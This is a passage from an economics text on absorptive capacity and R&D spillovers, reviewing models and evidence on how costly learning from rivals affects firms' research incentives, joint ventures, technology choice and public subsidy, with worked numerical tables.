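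The ratings of outside sources gave a similar ranking. Universities had the largest coefficient, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers. Cohen and Levinthal had predicted this order from how closely each source's knowledge fits a firm's needs. The evidence for the exact order is limited, though, because the difference between government laboratories and materials suppliers was significant in two of the three methods, and the difference between materials and equipment suppliers in only one.

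Cohen and Levinthal measured leaks indirectly, through appropriability, the degree to which a firm keeps the profits from its own research. Higher appropriability means smaller leaks. Managers had also rated how well six methods, including patents, secrecy and a head start, protected their new products and processes, and Cohen and Levinthal used the highest of the six ratings as their measure of appropriability.

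They then checked whether the effect of appropriability varied between industries as the model predicts. Better protection raised research intensity more in industries that relied mainly on applied science, where learning should be easier and leaks should therefore do more to discourage research. It also raised intensity more where the four largest firms had a bigger share of the market, and each firm therefore had more to fear from a rival's progress. The result for industries with price-sensitive customers had the predicted sign but was significant in only one of the three methods.

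These results show that leaks discourage research less in some settings than in others, but not that leaks ever increase it. To test for an increase, Cohen and Levinthal ran separate regressions on the four broad industries for which they had enough lines of business: food processing, chemicals, machinery and electrical equipment. In chemicals and electrical equipment, research intensity was higher where leaks were larger, after they controlled for demand and technological opportunity. The Tobit estimates were also positive but just missed significance at the 5 percent level. Electrical equipment includes semiconductors, the subject of Japan's VLSI programme, so the effect appeared in the kind of industry where the absorption argument ought to apply best.

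### How much the regressions can support

Cohen and Levinthal wrote that the results for chemicals and electrical equipment do not directly test their model. These results are suggestive mostly because they agree with the results on appropriability across the whole sample.

The data are a cross-section of industries over one period, so they cannot show what happened when leaks grew or learning became harder. The survey scores are averages for each line of business, so every unit in the same line has the same score. The test of the learning variables therefore rests on differences among at most 151 lines, not on 1,719 independent observations. The separate industry regressions covered far fewer lines, and Cohen and Levinthal had to simplify the equation to run them.

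A more serious worry is that causation may run the other way. Managers in industries that do a lot of research may rate physics or biology as more relevant because their own staff use it. That would produce a larger coefficient for basic science even if no firm did research in order to learn. The comparison between basic and applied fields also assumes that they differ mainly in how hard their findings are to use. Cohen and Levinthal attribute the exception of computer science to the speed of the field, which is plausible but weakens the test somewhat, since the same explanation could be used for other exceptions.

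*Mapping the two faces of R&D*, a later study of industries across twelve OECD countries, found that research helped industries both innovate and catch up with the technological leaders. This supports the idea that research serves two purposes, but it does not settle whether knowledge leaks make firms do more research.

### The 2015 reassessment

In 2015, Aghion and Jaravel revisited the 1989 article in the Economic Journal, where it had first appeared. They endorsed its central idea that leaks can make firms' research efforts complementary, so that more research by one firm raises the gain from research by another. In the 1989 equation, this happens because a rival's extra research increases X, which raises the reward for being able to absorb outside knowledge.

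Cohen and Levinthal were careful about what their result implies for policy. The increase in research they found is relative to a world without leaks, and firms may still do less research than would be best for society. In the two-firm illustration, each unit of research still gives the rival 0.25 of a unit that the firm is not paid for, so the problem Arrow described becomes smaller but remains. The 1989 result is therefore not a reason for governments to stop subsidising research.

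Aghion and Jaravel also argue that a firm or country with very little absorptive capacity may not respond to more outside knowledge at all. In the illustration, by contrast, the first unit of research is the most valuable, adding 11 units of knowledge, and it becomes more valuable still as outside knowledge grows. Grünfeld thought an S-shaped curve, with learning that is slow at first, then fast, then slow again, might be more realistic, but it would have made his game much harder to solve. On such a curve, the first few researchers absorb almost nothing, however much there is to learn. Leaks would then encourage research at firms that already have a working laboratory but do little for those without one, which is close to the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described.

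Leaks may have a further benefit missing from the 1989 model, in which whatever a rival learns from a firm is a loss to that firm. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) describes how outsiders who build on a company's published research can produce follow-on findings that the company then uses, and notes that companies that keep up their own research are better able to absorb these findings.

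## Do joint ventures still pay when learning from partners is costly?

A consortium member has to divide its research budget between the common programme and the laboratory that lets it use the programme's results. Suppose a consortium has five members with a budget of 20 each. Every member keeps x for its own laboratory and pays the rest into the pool, so the pool holds 5(20 − x). Each member ends up with this much knowledge:

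z = x + γ(x) × 5(20 − x)

If absorption is free, γ is 1 and the members should close their laboratories. When every member moves one unit of its budget into the pool, each loses one unit of its own findings and gains five from the pool. If they pool their entire budgets, z is 100, five times what a firm could find out alone.

Suppose the absorbed share is x/(x + 10), as in the earlier illustration. Members that pay in their whole budget can use none of the results. The members do best jointly if each keeps about 9.4 in-house. Each then absorbs a little under half of a pool of 53, and z is about 35. This is still 75 percent more than the 20 a firm would have on its own, but the gain was 400 percent before.

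The table replaces the 10 in the formula with smaller and larger numbers, which make absorption easier and harder.

| Number in the formula | Kept in-house per member | Size of the pool | Knowledge per member (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (absorption is free) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 5.9 | 70.6 | 55.4 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 53.2 | 35.1 |
| 40 | 14.8 | 26.1 | 21.8 |
| 80 or more | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In the second row absorption is fairly easy, and each member absorbs about 70 percent of the pool. Its knowledge still falls by almost half, because the members also had to take 29 units out of the pool to pay for their laboratories. At 80 the firms gain nothing by forming a consortium. A member that spends its whole budget in-house could absorb only a fifth of anything its partners shared. If the members together put five units into the pool, each would absorb one unit, the same amount it gave up.

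These choices are best for the group, but a single member would gain by cheating. If the other four contribute 10.6 each and the fifth contributes nothing, the fifth keeps a laboratory of 20 and absorbs two thirds of what the others share, for a total of about 48 instead of 35. With free absorption it would gain nothing by cheating, since a unit of research is worth the same to it in the consortium as in its own laboratory. Costly absorption therefore gives the members a further reason to fix contributions in a contract.

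The example also ignores competition among the members. In a real industry, when one member cuts its costs, it takes sales from the others.

### What a partner's research is worth

Leahy and Neary's model combines rivalry with costly absorption. Any number of firms first choose how much research to do and then compete on either output or price. Each firm's rivals do an amount of research X, of which the firm can use a part, y. That part depends on the firm's own research, on X and on δ, which runs from 0 (the firm can use everything) to 1 (it can use nothing). Leahy and Neary use δ to represent how complex the research is, how good the firm is at reverse engineering, and how far apart the firms' lines of research are.

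Let p be the extra rival research that a firm can use after doing one more unit of its own. Let r be the extra it can use after its rivals do one more unit. Two numbers then sum up the firm's position:

return to own research = 1 + βp

effective spillover = βr / (1 + βp)

A unit of the firm's own research returns 1 from its findings, plus βp from helping the firm learn from its rival. The effective spillover is the value to the firm of a unit of the rival's research divided by the value of a unit of its own. If everything leaks (β = 1), p is 0.2 and r is 0.6, a unit of the firm's own research is worth 1.2 and a unit of the rival's is worth 0.6, so the effective spillover is only 0.5.

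When absorption is free, p is 0, r is 1, and the effective spillover is β. Costly absorption lowers the effective spillover in two ways. The firm misses some of what its rival finds, which reduces the numerator, and its own research now helps it learn, which raises the denominator.

A firm that sets its own budget therefore has more reason to do research when absorption is costly, because it earns more from each unit of research and less of the benefit goes to its rivals. A joint venture has less reason, because it mainly leads members to count the benefits their research brings one another, and those benefits are now smaller. Leahy and Neary show that the venture still increases research if the effective spillover is above a certain threshold, and that difficulty of absorption lowers the effective spillover towards this threshold without changing the threshold itself. For two firms that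 compete on output with linear demand, the threshold is the familiar 0.5.

### A case with two equal firms

The formula that they took from Kamien and Zang makes this concrete:

y = (1 − δ) × x^δ × X^(1 − δ)

If δ is 0.5 and rivals double their research, the amount a firm can use rises by only about 41 percent.

When two firms do equal research, p is δ(1 − δ) and r is (1 − δ)², so

effective spillover = β(1 − δ)² / (1 + βδ(1 − δ))

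In the next table, β is 1, so all research findings leak whether or not the firms cooperate. The research figures come from the same invented two-firm market as the earlier comparison of separate and joint budgets.

| Difficulty (δ) | Return to own research | Effective spillover | Research per firm, separate budgets | Research per firm, joint budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 3.60 |
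| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.74 | 1.93 | 3.17 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.47 | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 3.60 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 3.41 | 1.51 |

When absorption is free, the venture almost triples research. When δ is 0.5, the effective spillover is 0.2 and the venture cuts research by more than 40 percent. The two columns are equal near δ = 0.23, so the venture no longer adds research there, even though each firm can still use 77 percent of what the other finds, which most managers would probably call easy learning.

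If less than everything leaks, the venture loses its advantage at a lower δ. Rearranging the formula shows that joint budgets raise research only when β exceeds 1/((1 − δ)(2 − 3δ)). This threshold is 0.5 when δ is 0, about 0.65 when δ is 0.1 and about 0.89 when δ is 0.2. When δ is above about 0.23, joint budgets don't raise research even if everything leaks.

The top rows are the least reliable. In *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000), Amir argues that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model is of doubtful validity for large leaks, because the two firms' combined research then has increasing returns to scale. As Grünfeld explains the objection, a firm could do better by giving a research dollar to its competitor than by spending it in its own laboratory. The model therefore probably overstates the gains from a joint venture where absorption is easy. The drop down the last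 column may be too steep as a result, but its direction doesn't depend on this flaw.

### Who gains from the venture

Governments have helped pay for joint ventures on the understanding that they serve the public. *Business Strategies Towards the Creation, Absorption and Dissemination of New Technologies* (Wiethaus, 2005) reports that the European Commission covered up to half the costs of selected ventures and estimated that it had funded more than 5,000 between 1994 and 1998.

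Leahy and Neary measure welfare as the combined gain of firms and their customers. They prove, under some conditions on the shape of demand and market stability, that the harder absorption is, the more knowledge must spill over between firms before a joint venture improves on separate budgets. In their diagrams, which assume two firms and linear demand, the advantage of cooperation disappears quickly as the difficulty of absorption, δ, rises from 0.

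Joint ventures still raise their members' profits when learning from partners is costly. In the hypothetical market with δ at 0.5 and β at 1, setting research budgets jointly raises each firm's profit from 10.1 to 12.0, while the two firms' total output falls from 9.6 to 8.0. The firms save on research that would mostly have taken sales from each other, and customers pay higher prices. Firms' eagerness to join a venture is therefore poor evidence that a government should help them do it.

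Even where a joint venture helps, it may not make up the whole shortfall in research. Leahy and Neary point out that when leaks are large, partners who maximise joint profit still have less incentive to do research than would be best for society, because they don't count their customers' gains.

### Why sharing everything may not be enough

The comparison so far understates the benefits of joint ventures, because it gives the separate firms the same β as the partners. Partners usually agree to share their results, and economists had generally concluded that a venture with full sharing always benefits society. Leahy and Neary accept that sharing helps a venture, but they object that it raises β without changing δ, because a member that receives every report from the programme still has to understand them.

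The proof starts from the extreme case. If δ is 1, nobody can use anyone else's research, so how much the partners share doesn't matter. Cooperation then only lets rivals agree to do less research than they would under competition, which normally leaves society worse off. If welfare changes smoothly with δ, the same must hold for values somewhat below 1. So for every β, there is some level of difficulty δ above which separate research budgets are better for society than a venture that shares everything.

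This shows only that such a level exists, and it could be too close to 1 to matter in practice. The next table shows where it falls in the same market as before, assuming that half of each firm's research leaks when the firms are separate and all of it reaches the partner when they cooperate.

| Difficulty (δ) | Profit per firm, separate | Profit per firm, venture | Total gain with customers, separate | Total gain with customers, venture |
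|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 16.2 | 56.0 | 90.7 |
| 0.25 | 10.7 | 13.6 | 57.2 | 68.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| 0.75 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 50.0 | 48.1 |

When members share their research fully, the venture helps up to a δ of just under 0.6, compared with about 0.23 under equal leaks. If only a fifth of each firm's research would have leaked without the venture, the limit rises to a little under 0.8, because a venture does more good where firms would otherwise learn little from one another. In the last row, the members' profits still rise by a third, but their customers lose more than the members gain.

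The result depends heavily on the assumption that a venture cannot change δ. Partners who lend each other engineers or build a prototype together may learn things that no report would teach them. If a venture shares everything and also lowers δ from 0.75 to 0.5, the total gain is 56.0, compared with 50.0 for the separate firms. Customers still lose slightly because output is a little lower, but the members gain much more than customers lose. The result is therefore a warning about ventures that circulate findings and leave members to make sense of them, but a much weaker argument against ventures that spend part of their budget on teaching.

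### Public research as an alternative

Firms also need their own research to use T, the knowledge from outside the industry. Leahy and Neary add this learning effect to the denominator of the effective spillover. The numerator, the value of a rival's unit of research, does not change, so the effective spillover falls as T grows.

They conclude that public research, besides lowering costs directly, makes each firm less afraid of helping its competitors. With a direct subsidy, officials must choose which projects to fund, and firms can lobby for the money. Raising the general level of research avoids much of this, although a government would still have to account for its cost.

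Joint ventures are less useful where public research is plentiful, because firms already have a good reason to do research on their own, which leaves less underinvestment for a venture to correct.

The proof requires that learning from universities does not make rivals' research more useful to a firm. This is a strong requirement because Cohen and Levinthal argue that knowing one thing makes related things easier to learn. A company that has absorbed the university science behind a new material may be much better at understanding what its competitors do with it. If so, more public research could raise the effective spillover, which would strengthen the case for joint budgets.

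The disagreement over subsidies is sharper. Leahy and Neary find that when research is harder to absorb, the gap between its value to society and its value to the firm doing it narrows, because less of it reaches other firms. In the two-firm case with an effective spillover of 0.2, a unit of research cuts the firms' combined unit costs by 1.2 times as much as it cuts the firm's own. If absorption were free and spillovers were complete, the ratio would be 2. This suggests that governments have less reason to subsidize research.

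Graevenitz (2004), in *Spillovers Reconsidered*, finds that absorptive capacity strengthens the case for government intervention, whether leaks between firms raise or lower research. In the model, a government sets a research subsidy and two firms then choose how much research to do. If a firm's own research and outside research are complements, leaks may well encourage firms to do more.

The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Leahy and Neary ask what happens as outside knowledge becomes harder to use. Graevenitz compares industries where outside knowledge merely adds to a firm's own with industries where each makes the other more productive. The two kinds of knowledge can strongly complement each other even in an industry where little knowledge passes between firms. Subsidies also raise a different question from joint ventures, because a subsidy pays firms to do more research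 without requiring rivals to agree on a budget.

### Other models

Grünfeld, whose paper was published in a journal in 2003, reached a similar result in a different way. In his two-firm model, a joint venture raises research only if each firm absorbs more than about 61.8 percent of the other's research, compared with d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's threshold of 50 percent. He concluded that joint ventures will increase research in fewer cases.

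The new figure of 61.8 percent is the old rule in different units. When a firm absorbs 61.8 percent, one more unit of in-house research is worth 1.236 to it, counting the learning. Dividing 0.618 by 1.236 gives an effective spillover of 0.5, which is also where Leahy and Neary put the boundary.

The two models differ on how much a firm must absorb before a joint venture adds research, and on whether the size of research budgets matters. With the Kamien and Zang formula, a firm has to absorb 77 percent, because it takes in a smaller fraction of each new unit its rival produces than of the rival's research as a whole. The effective spillover between equal firms stays the same however much research they do. In Grünfeld's model, firms that do more research absorb more, so the effective spillover rises with the size of their laboratories. With the formula x/(x + 10) and no public research, a venture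 would begin to add research once each firm did about 16 units on its own. Ventures would then be most useful among firms that already have big laboratories, although one would expect the opposite if ventures were meant to let their members do without them.

He also found that separate firms always do more research when they need it to learn from each other than when the same share of knowledge reaches them for free. A joint venture therefore has less to add.

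His welfare results depend on market size. In a small market (size 0.5 on his scale), the total gain to society is 0.60 when research quickly makes a firm better at learning and 0.21 when this learning effect is weak. In a large market (size 20), the order reverses, with a gain of 594 for the strong effect and 979 for the weak one. A strong learning effect in a large market also leads both firms to cut back on research. In every case, the total gain was at least as high as with no spillovers. These simulations cover firms that set separate budgets, so they do not directly compare the welfare effects of joint ventures.

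*Spillovers, Appropriability, and R&D* (Martin 2002) is the exception to the general pessimism. As Leahy and Neary describe the model, two firms race for an innovation and the winner licenses it to the loser. Cooperation raises welfare even if nothing leaks while the research is under way. They attribute this gain to both firms using the new technology, even though the research behind it does not spread. A consortium member that can license a working process does not have to reconstruct it from its partner's results, and may get most of the benefit with little research of its own.

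### One kind of research or two

All the formulas above assume that the same spending produces both new findings and the ability to use other people's findings. Wiethaus objects that a firm can pay to imitate without inventing anything. He cites a 1981 study by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, which found that imitating a product cost up to 65 percent, on average, of what innovating cost. Much of the money spent on imitation went on things such as pilot plants and product specifications, which give a rival nothing new to learn from.

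In his model, two firms each choose how much to spend on innovation and how much on absorption. The firms absorb more when they act separately, and they usually innovate more as well. Cooperation leads to faster technical progress only if patents are extremely weak and absorption is easy. For some parameter values, cooperation never speeds progress, even when nothing protects the results.

But Wiethaus also finds an advantage of cooperation that the other models cannot represent. A firm acting alone counts everything it gains by absorbing but ignores how much its inventions lower its rival's costs, so it spends too much on absorbing relative to inventing. Partners count both effects, so even if they do less research, they achieve any given reduction in costs with the least total spending.

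Anna Hammerschmidt's 2009 article, also called *Absorptive Capacity*, makes the same split between inventive and absorptive research for firms that act separately. These firms invest more in absorptive research when more knowledge leaks between them. Total research rises only if this increase outweighs the drop in inventive research that comes from relying on others' inventions.

This suggests that the laboratory a consortium member keeps might look quite different from the one it had before. It would need people who can test, adapt and copy, and perhaps few who invent.

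### What the models take for granted

These models assume identical firms, which split a venture's costs and benefits equally. Grünfeld regards this assumption as a limitation of his own work because real firms differ greatly in technology and in their ability to learn. If two members pay equal subscriptions but one absorbs two thirds of the pooled knowledge and the other one third, the second pays the same for half as much and must also compete with a better-informed rival. A venture could therefore raise total research and still leave its weaker members worse off than if nobody had joined.

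Leahy and Neary also consider only small improvements in production processes, which they think fits the industries where absorptive capacity has mattered most, such as cars, microelectronics and pharmaceuticals. The assumption fits pharmaceuticals only loosely, because a company that fails to absorb a finding about a disease may miss a product altogether rather than make the same product at a slightly higher cost.

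Finally, these models, like that of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, leave out duplicated work. If the four firms that each spent $10 million on the same problem joined forces, they would spend less on research, and much of that cut would count as a loss in the models. Costly absorption weakens the argument that joint ventures are needed to make firms do more research. A separate argument, that joint ventures stop firms from paying four times for one result, still holds as long as the laboratories needed to absorb that result cost less than the duplicated work did.

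## Do firms choose research that others can learn from?

Leahy and Neary treated the difficulty of absorption as a fixed feature of an industry. But firms have some control over it, because they choose how to do their research as well as how much to do. A chip maker can work with the same materials and methods as its competitors, so their engineers can easily follow one another's results, or it can develop a process that makes sense only in its own factories. This choice affects what kind of laboratory a consortium member keeps.

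### Broad and firm-specific research

Kamien and Zang (2000), in *Meet me halfway*, added the choice of approach to the two-firm model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin. The firms first choose a research approach, then a research budget, and finally how much to produce. Let s be the specificity of a firm's approach, from 0 for broad research to 1 for research that is useful only to the firm itself. (Kamien and Zang write it as δ, which stands for difficulty here.) The amount of firm 2's research that firm 1 can use is

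β(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) × x₁^s₁ × x₂^(1 − s₁)

Either firm can stop the flow in both directions by setting its own s to 1, which makes one of the brackets zero. The powers determine how much firm 1's learning depends on its own research. If s₁ is 0, its own research makes no difference to what it learns, and the higher s₁ is, the more it matters.

Suppose everything leaks (β = 1), firm 1 does 4 units of research, and firm 2 does 9. If both firms set s at 0.5, firm 1 gains 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 1.5 units from its rival. If both set s at 0, firm 1 gains all 9.

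Kamien and Zang found that partners in a joint venture choose identical broad approaches. In the earlier invented two-firm market, with β = 1, partners who set their budgets jointly earn 16.2 each if both approaches are fully broad and 10.1 each if both are fully specific. According to Kamien and Zang, rivals choose firm-specific research to avoid helping each other, and choose broad research only when there is no danger of involuntary spillovers. In the formula, that means β = 0, where the approach doesn't affect either firm's costs.

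The result for partners is a problem for the absorption explanation, because at s = 0 a firm can use everything its partner finds without doing any research. Members of a venture that settles on a broad approach would therefore not need their own laboratories to learn from each other. But a common approach cannot remove every difficulty that Cohen and Levinthal listed. Two firms that use the same method may still have trouble learning each other's unwritten know-how.

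### Why rivals might choose the same approach

Wiethaus challenged the result for rivals in *Absorptive capacity and connectedness* (2005). He cites Lim's finding that IBM, Motorola, Intel, AMD and other chip makers all used copper for the wiring between circuit elements. Aluminium and other ways of depositing copper were also feasible. Wiethaus infers that the firms gave up some control over their findings to stay connected to outside knowledge.

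The example is only suggestive, since competitors may converge on a technology because it is the best one. Wiethaus's theoretical argument is stronger. His model drops the link between a firm's own research and its ability to learn, so firm 1 can use β(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)x₂ of firm 2's research. He found two stable outcomes, one in which both rivals choose fully specific research, as Kamien and Zang said, and another in which both choose nearly identical broad research. In the second outcome, s is 0 when β is below 0.884 and at most about 0.06 otherwise.

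The next table shows why rivals might prefer to be alike. It applies Kamien and Zang's formula to the same invented market, with β at 1 and separate budgets.

| Specificity of both firms (s) | Research per firm | Total output | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 7.7 | 13.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 8.9 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.01 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.75 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 7.7 | 8.3 |

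Each firm's unit cost falls by 2.57 in both the top and bottom rows, and customers pay the same price. But with fully broad research, each firm does only half the work and gets the rest from its rival, so its profit is 60 percent higher. Firms whose research is specific have to spend heavily to keep up with each other, which cancels out much of the benefit. Fully broad research removes this pressure because each firm shares any gain the other makes.

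Customers would do better at an intermediate value, s = 0.25, where output is highest because each firm still has a reason to do a good deal of research and also learns from its rival. Firms would not stop there on their own, since they earn more by becoming fully broad.

The slight dip in profit at s = 0.75 helps explain how both outcomes can be stable. When research is nearly all specific, a little openness mainly makes each firm's own research more productive, which intensifies competition. In Wiethaus's simulations of Kamien and Zang's model, firms gain by becoming more alike on one side of a turning point and by becoming more specific on the other. Similar industries could therefore end up with opposite approaches to research, depending on where they started.

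Wiethaus could not solve Kamien and Zang's model algebraically, so his evidence that it has a second outcome comes from simulations. He also reports that Kamien and Zang agreed that their calculation of how a rival responds to a change in approach was incorrect in general, although it holds when research is fully specific.

He argues that rivals are more likely to settle on the broad outcome because both earn more from it. A firm that chooses broad research also loses nothing if its rival chooses fully specific research, because no knowledge then flows in either direction.

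This argument depends on the firms being similar. In Wiethaus's model, with budgets held fixed, a firm gains by opening up only if its rival does more than half as much research as it does. Wiethaus connects this with studies by Eric von Hippel and Stephan Schrader, who found that engineers at competing firms traded information when they expected something comparable in return.

It also depends on a shared approach letting both firms learn from each other at the same time. He contrasts it with a 1999 model by Joanna Poyago-Theotoky in which each firm decides how much of its knowledge to disclose. In that model, disclosure helps the rival and brings the firm nothing in return, so competing firms disclose nothing. A consortium that asks members to hand over reports therefore faces more resistance than one that asks them to adopt common methods and materials.

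Kaiser (2002), in *R&D with Spillovers and Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, built on Kamien and Zang's results with a game in which firms decide whether to cooperate, then set their research budgets, and finally compete in the product market. He found that cooperating firms spend more on research than firms that don't cooperate if spillovers are large enough, and that the effect depends on how competitive the market is. Bae (2016), in *R&D Spillovers with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, summarises Kaiser's main result as a rise in spending when research becomes less general, provided it was fairly general to begin with. The top three rows of the table follow this pattern.

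### Agreeing on a technology without agreeing on a budget

Rivals that would all gain by using the same technology still have to coordinate on which one to use. In *Cooperative R&D with endogenous technology differentiation*, Gil Moltó, Georgantzís and Orts Ríos place the available technologies on a line from 0 to 1. The share of research that leaks between two firms is (1 − d)S, where d is the distance between their technologies and S is the largest share that could leak. In their example, a manufacturer chooses between biotechnology and a traditional chemical process, and can learn little from a rival that chose the other.

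They found that separate firms want about 90 to 100 percent of their research to reach each other. The firms want identical technologies if S is below the ideal share, and a small distance between their technologies if it is above. The underlying condition is the same as in Wiethaus's simpler model, so the two results are not independent evidence.

But all the technologies are equally good, so firms that choose at the same time may easily pick different ones. Gil Moltó and her co-authors see this as a reason for patent pools, in which firms license complementary patents to one another. In their model, a pool coordinates the choice of technology but leaves each firm to set its own research budget. A joint venture coordinates both and always chooses identical technologies.

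A pool may make firms more alike than is good for society. When research is fairly cheap and S is 1, the best distance for society is 0.27, but the pool chooses 0.07. Gil Molto, Georgantzís and Orts (2005) also warned in the journal version, *Cooperative R&D with Endogenous Technology Differentiation*, that firms may differ less than they should.

In the invented market, the harm is small. With S at 1, when firms choose the distance they prefer, they and their customers gain a total of 56.6, compared with 57.4 at the distance that is best for society. If the firms also set their budgets jointly, the total gain is 90.7, although Amir's objection to the model at large leaks applies to this figure. Whether firms set their budgets jointly therefore matters far more than whether their technologies are slightly too similar. In this model, a consortium with a common approach but no common budget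 is like a patent pool, and its members would do less research than if they had stayed apart.

Gil Moltó and her co-authors also say that joint ventures always serve society better than separate budgets, but their proof compares the two only where S is about 0.7 or more. In the invented market with S at 0.2, the total gain is 46.9 with a venture and 51.1 without one, because the partners agree to do less research.

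These models, like the earlier ones, leave out duplicated work, the main drawback of a common approach. In a later paper, Wiethaus describes β as the fraction of a firm's knowledge that its partner does not already have. On that reading, β should fall as the firms' approaches converge, reducing the gain from being alike. The model in *Absorptive capacity and innovation* does make cooperation depend on cognitive distance, or how differently two firms think about their field. A consortium member's likely compromise is a laboratory that uses the common methods but works on different problems.

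### Giving absorption its own budget

Wiethaus's model of innovation and imitation gives absorption a budget of its own. A firm spends n on invention and m on absorption, and its unit cost falls by

n₁ + β × m₁^δ × n₂^(1 − δ)

Here β measures how weakly patents protect a finding, and δ measures how hard the finding is to learn. Wiethaus gives the example of biotech drugs, which have weak patent protection but are hard to copy because their manufacturing process is so variable. Conventional drugs have strong patent protection but are easy to copy once the patent expires.

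The next table shows his solutions converted to the scale of the invented market, with β set to 1. The two kinds of research have separate costs, n² for n and m² for m.

| Difficulty (δ) | Invention, separate budgets | Absorption, separate budgets | Invention, joint budgets | Absorption, joint budgets | Fall in unit cost, separate | Fall in unit cost, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 0 | 3.60 | 0 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
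| 0.2 | 1.78 | 0.93 | 2.42 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.32 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 0.94 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.96 | 2.67 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

Partners spend less on absorption than separate firms do because a firm that absorbs a finding becomes a stronger competitor to its partner, which gains nothing in return. A separate firm counts only its own gain in output. Partners also subtract the rival's loss, which is half as large as that gain, so their incentive to absorb is half as strong.

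Invention also helps the partner, so partners invent more than separate firms if absorption is easy enough, much as in Leahy and Neary's model. In the hypothetical market, the venture reduces costs faster only if δ is below about 0.32, and this limit is lower when leaks are smaller. At δ = 0.2, partners invent more than separate firms only if β is above about 0.8.

The bottom rows probably overstate how well separate firms do. As δ approaches 1, the amount a firm absorbs approaches βm₁, so spending on absorption cuts its costs even if its rival has discovered almost nothing, as a second invention laboratory would. Kamien and Zang's formula avoids this problem because its bracketed terms reduce the flow to zero.

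Partners save only a little by dividing their money more efficiently. Achieving their reduction in costs with the separate firms' mix would cost about 4 percent more at δ = 0.5 and about 6 percent more at δ = 0.2. This saving seems too small to decide whether a government should support a venture.

### Why the models disagree about total spending

When more knowledge leaks, separate firms have less reason to invent and more reason to learn from others. Hammerschmidt (2006) calls these the free-rider effect and the absorptive capacity effect in *A Strategic Investment Game with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, an early version of her model with inventive and absorptive research. In Bae's model, separate firms also have two research budgets, and their total research falls as leaks grow because inventive research drops by more than absorptive research rises.

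Wiethaus's figures show that leakage can raise or lower a firm's total research spending. In the invented market, each firm spends 6.6 on research if nothing leaks. If everything leaks, it spends 4.0 when δ is 0.2 and 8.4 when δ is 0.5. Firms spend less when learning is easy because they can rely on each other's research, but they have to spend more to absorb it when learning is harder. Bae assumes that the first steps in absorption are extremely productive and that later ones add less and less, so a firm does not need a large absorptive budget to exploit its rival's work. Which model is closer to the truth therefore depends on how quickly the returns to spending on absorption diminish, which probably differs between industries.

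Bae also finds that firms acting alone do too little inventive research and too much absorptive research for society's good. He suggests this could justify subsidizing inventive research and taxing absorptive research. Wiethaus agrees that firms acting alone put too much of their money into absorption. But a tax would be hard to apply, because firms could easily relabel one kind of research as the other.

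Ben Youssef, Breton and Zaccour (2012), in *Cooperating and Non-cooperating Firms in Inventive and Absorptive Research* (*Journal of Optimization Theory and Applications*), compare two firms with separate budgets to the same firms in a joint venture. In both cases, the firms always invest more in inventive research than in absorptive research, and the efficiency of absorptive research has almost no effect on the outcome, which suggests that absorption hardly matters.

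The likely reason is that some knowledge flows between the firms in their model even without absorptive research, so making that research more efficient changes little. In Wiethaus's and Bae's models, a firm that spends nothing on absorption learns nothing from its rival, unless learning takes no effort. The assumption that some knowledge flows freely suits firms whose staff already know the subject well enough to understand a competitor's patent, but it fits poorly with a firm that has closed its laboratory.

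Wiethaus also finds that firms spend at least as much on invention as on absorption. This agreement comes partly from the shared assumption that the firms are identical, since two identical firms cannot both rely on copying each other. Real firms can specialise. Wiethaus cites Nathan Rosenberg and Edward Steinmueller, who observed in 1988 that Japanese firms were very good at absorbing American innovations, while American firms were good at innovating but poor at imitating. A consortium can likewise let its members concentrate on absorption, because the inventing happens in the common programme.

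### Absorptive capacity as a threat or a concession

Firms may also choose their absorptive capacity for its effect on other firms. Another paper in Wiethaus's dissertation considers a monopolist that commits to being able to absorb the inventions of any firm that enters its market. A potential entrant then always puts less effort into inventing. If the two firms would compete fiercely on price, enough of this excess capacity makes the monopolist more innovative than the entrant, and the monopoly tends to last. A laboratory built for this purpose could be profitable even if it never absorbed anything. In a consortium, a dominant member's large laboratory might similarly discourage smaller members from bringing in their best ideas.

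Partners who need each other's effort may instead help each other learn. *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) models alliances in which the main problem is making collaboration work. In some cases the partners race to learn from each other. In others, a firm reduces its own absorptive capacity or makes its operations more transparent to help its partner learn. A consortium member could therefore have reason to keep a smaller laboratory than it needs for learning, if a larger one would make its partners hold back.

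## Does outside knowledge pay more for firms that do more research themselves?

In most of the models, a firm that does more research gets more out of what other firms know. The 1989 regressions tested this only indirectly, by estimating whether firms spend more on research where they have more to learn. Economists later compared the results of firms that do their own research, firms that acquire technology from outside, and firms that do both.

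### Four numbers

Two activities are complements when doing one raises the gain from doing the other. Let Π be some measure of a firm's success, such as the share of its sales that comes from new products. The first number in the brackets is 1 if the firm does its own research ("make") and 0 if it does not. The second is 1 if the firm acquires technology from outside ("buy") and 0 if it does not. Making and buying are complements if

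Π(1,1) − Π(0,0) > [Π(1,0) − Π(0,0)] + [Π(0,1) − Π(0,0)]

A firm's own research and its use of outside knowledge are complements if the gain from doing both, compared with doing neither, is larger than the sum of the gains from doing each alone. If it is smaller, they are substitutes.

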